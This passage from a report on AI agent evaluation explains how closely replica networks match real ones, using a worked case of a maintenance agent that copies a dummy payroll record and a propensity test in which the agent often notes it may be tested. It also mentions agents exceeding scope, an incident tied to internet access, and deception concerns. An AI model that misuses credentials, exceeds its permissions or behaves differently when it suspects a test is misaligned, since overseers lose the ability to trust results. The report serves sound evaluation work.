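| | Capability claim | Propensity claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Told at 6 pm to copy the payroll database, the maintenance agent can do so by 8 am | When a job needs a permission the agent lacks, it uses an employee's password instead of asking |
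| Target system | The firm's network of 400 hosts on 1 December 2026 | The same |
| Replica | 40 virtual machines covering 19 of 20 roles, with all the firm's accounts; 25% of hosts are weak, against 2.5% at the firm | The same machines, with a simulated manager and a working day's mail |
| Agent | The installed model with its safeguards on, plus a hijacker's tools | The installed model with its safeguards on and its usual tools |
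| Outside connections, as tested | A package mirror and a stand-in for the hijacker's server; every other connection failed | Imitation update servers and a simulated mailbox; every other connection failed |
| Known-answer tests | The specialists' route works, and accounts lock after five wrong passwords | The installation asks for approval, and a request for access gets a reply |
| Result | The agent copied a dummy payroll record in 8 of 10 runs, typically after 50 minutes of searching and 3 hours of other work | The agent used the password in 0 of 50 runs |
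| Verdict | Carries over | No evidence about the firm |

The statement also lists the mismatches that remain.

| Claim | Mismatch and size | Direction and evidence | Could it reverse the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 40 hosts instead of 400 | Makes the attack faster; by calculation, searching the firm's network takes about ten times as long | No: 8 hours 20 minutes of searching plus 3 hours is within the 14 available |
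| Capability | No routes through the 360 missing hosts | Makes the attack harder, because those hosts could only add routes | No: the attack already works |
| Capability | A package mirror instead of the internet | Makes the attack harder; the log shows four refused downloads | No: the attack already works |
| Propensity | A judging model recognises the password job (AUROC 0.91, against 0.56 for ordinary jobs) | Unknown: suspicion could improve the agent's behaviour or worsen it | Yes |
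| Propensity | The simulated manager replies in 2 minutes; the real one takes about 4 hours, according to helpdesk records | Probably makes the agent behave better, because asking costs it little time | Yes |

The capability result applies to the real network because an engineer later found every step of the route there, including the stored password, the firewall rule and the backup server's login to payroll. The 80% success rate doesn't, because the replica's smaller size raises it and its missing routes lower it. The firm doesn't need the rate to decide whether to close the route, since knowing that the route works is enough.

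The propensity result is less reassuring than it looks, because the agent's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 31 of the 50 runs. The other 19 runs, taken alone, are compatible with a misuse rate as high as 15%. Nobody knows in how many of those 19 the agent recognised the test without mentioning it, but if it did so in 14, only five informative runs remain and the limit rises to 45%.

If the manager's quick replies had been the only mismatch, the measured rate would have been a lower bound on the real rate. A lower bound of zero is useless, but if the agent had used the password in 10 of 50 runs, the firm would have learned that the real rate was probably at least 20%, allowing for sampling error. The same mismatch can therefore invalidate a reassuring result without invalidating a worrying one.

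Calder Freight should close the payroll route now, and it should not rely on the 0 in 50 result to let the agent work unsupervised. The engineers can rewrite the maintenance request, slow down the simulated manager, and rerun the propensity test without rebuilding any servers.

### When a single score is useful

This twin is good enough for one claim but not the other, which a single fidelity score would not have shown. Similarly, Seah and colleagues found that one overall pass rate was hard to interpret when the test scenarios posed different risks, and they preferred a rate for each scenario.

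Still, someone comparing hundreds of replicas can't study each one in this detail. RangeFactory had 1,148 networks left after its checks, and writing a fidelity statement for each, at half an hour apiece, would take one person more than 14 working weeks. A single score makes the job manageable, and Tao and colleagues' mismatch value helped pick good twins out of a hundred. It worked because all the twins served the same task and the researchers had checked the value against results on real equipment.

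A sensible procedure is to reject every replica that fails a known-answer test, rank the rest by a score designed for the claim, and write full statements for the few that rank highest.

### How a replica goes stale

Calder Freight's twin will be out of date as soon as the firm acts on the result and removes the payroll login, which the twin will still contain. Other changes happen more gradually. If the attack depends on six settings, and each has a 3% chance of changing in any month, the chance that all six are still the same is 58% after three months and 11% after a year. New software and accounts can also open routes that the twin lacks. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), which proposes a way to test agents that look for security flaws, treats the list of known flaws as something to update continuously rather than as a fixed answer key.

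A replica can also become a less reliable test once people publish its solution. Later models may learn the solution in training or find it online, which raises their scores without making them better at attacking an unfamiliar network. The training data for a 2027 model may well describe the router mistake in Zero Energy. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. *AgentCyberRange* includes cases with no public attack instructions. To check for the problem, a builder can move the passwords, rename the machines, change the weakness that opens the route, and see whether the score falls.

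Checks on a replica go out of date as agents become more capable, even if nobody changes or publishes anything, because trial runs test only the parts of the replica that the agents reach. Mythos Preview got stuck in Cooling Tower's office systems, so its runs could not have revealed a fault in the industrial equipment beyond them. AISI also could not have checked in advance the unplanned paths that the Astra models used to solve Zero Energy.

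AISI's decision to allow internet access went out of date in the same way, because the connection stayed the same while agents became able to use it more persistently. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models. After the July 2026 incident, it admitted that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It had also not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction.

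### What should trigger a new check

| Trigger | What to repeat first |
|---|---|
| Somebody changes a firewall rule, an account or software on a route that the claim depends on | The comparison of permitted connections, then the complete solution |
| The firm changes the agent's model, tools or instructions | The tests of outside connections, then a few supervised runs, with somebody reading the transcripts |
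| A more capable model becomes available to attackers | The capability test with that model |
| The builder updates the replica's own software | All the known-answer tests |
| Somebody publishes the replica's solution | The test with changed details |
| An agent succeeds by a route that nobody expected, or acts outside its scope | The tests of outside connections, then a check of the route on the real system |
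| Somebody wants to use the result for a new claim | The list of mismatches, judged against that claim |
| Three months pass without any of these | The inventories and permitted connections |

The known-answer tests and the connection checks come early because they are quick, and failing either one can invalidate a result. The slower comparisons of logs and timings can usually wait, unless the claim is about a defender that reads this data.

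Rechecking a replica on a fixed date is a useful backstop, but once a year would be too rare. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* cites an estimate by METR that AI capability in software engineering has doubled roughly every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, capability grows about sevenfold in a year. Because this growth is the reason to check again, AISI plans to repeat the search for flaws in its own cloud platform as model capabilities change, rather than on a fixed schedule.

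### What official guidance asks testers to disclose

Government bodies from nine countries and the European Union wrote the International Network's guidance, published in July 2026. Under the guidance, testers should state what they are measuring and why, and record the model version, the provider and all relevant settings. They should document whether safeguards were on, justify the choice, and keep full logs, including the agent's interactions with its environment. If a model's output mentions that it may be in a test, testers should report this with the results and discuss how it affects those results.

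Calder Freight's statement needs all of this, but its two verdicts depend on questions that the guidance does not answer. The guidance calls for test conditions that reflect real use as far as is practical, but does not explain how to measure how closely a replica matches a particular network. It excludes propensity tests, the design of new tests and the interpretation of results. It also excludes tests of agents, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them, and it refers readers elsewhere for topics such as sandbox configuration. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further in one respect, by requiring developers to show that their evaluations have external validity, meaning that the results generalise to real conditions.

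The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted practices that cover agents and the reporting of results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that they are voluntary and apply to automated benchmarks. In August, NIST (2026) announced a broader draft framework, TEVV-Athlon, for assessing the real-world impact of AI systems, including agents.

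In the joint exercise that Seah and colleagues describe, one task's prompt named a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. They recommend verifying that every task is solvable and considering whether to exclude results from tasks where faults repeatedly cause failure. They also found that a simulated GitHub search tool rejected common search syntax, so agents got errors when they used it like the real one. A fidelity statement should list such departures from the real tool, because readers can't infer them from the score.

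Testing still lacks standards for internet access. Irregular wrote in August 2026 that the field urgently needed to discuss such standards for tests of unreleased models, and promised a white paper. For now, a reader who wants to know what an agent could reach has to rely on what the tester chose to measure and publish.
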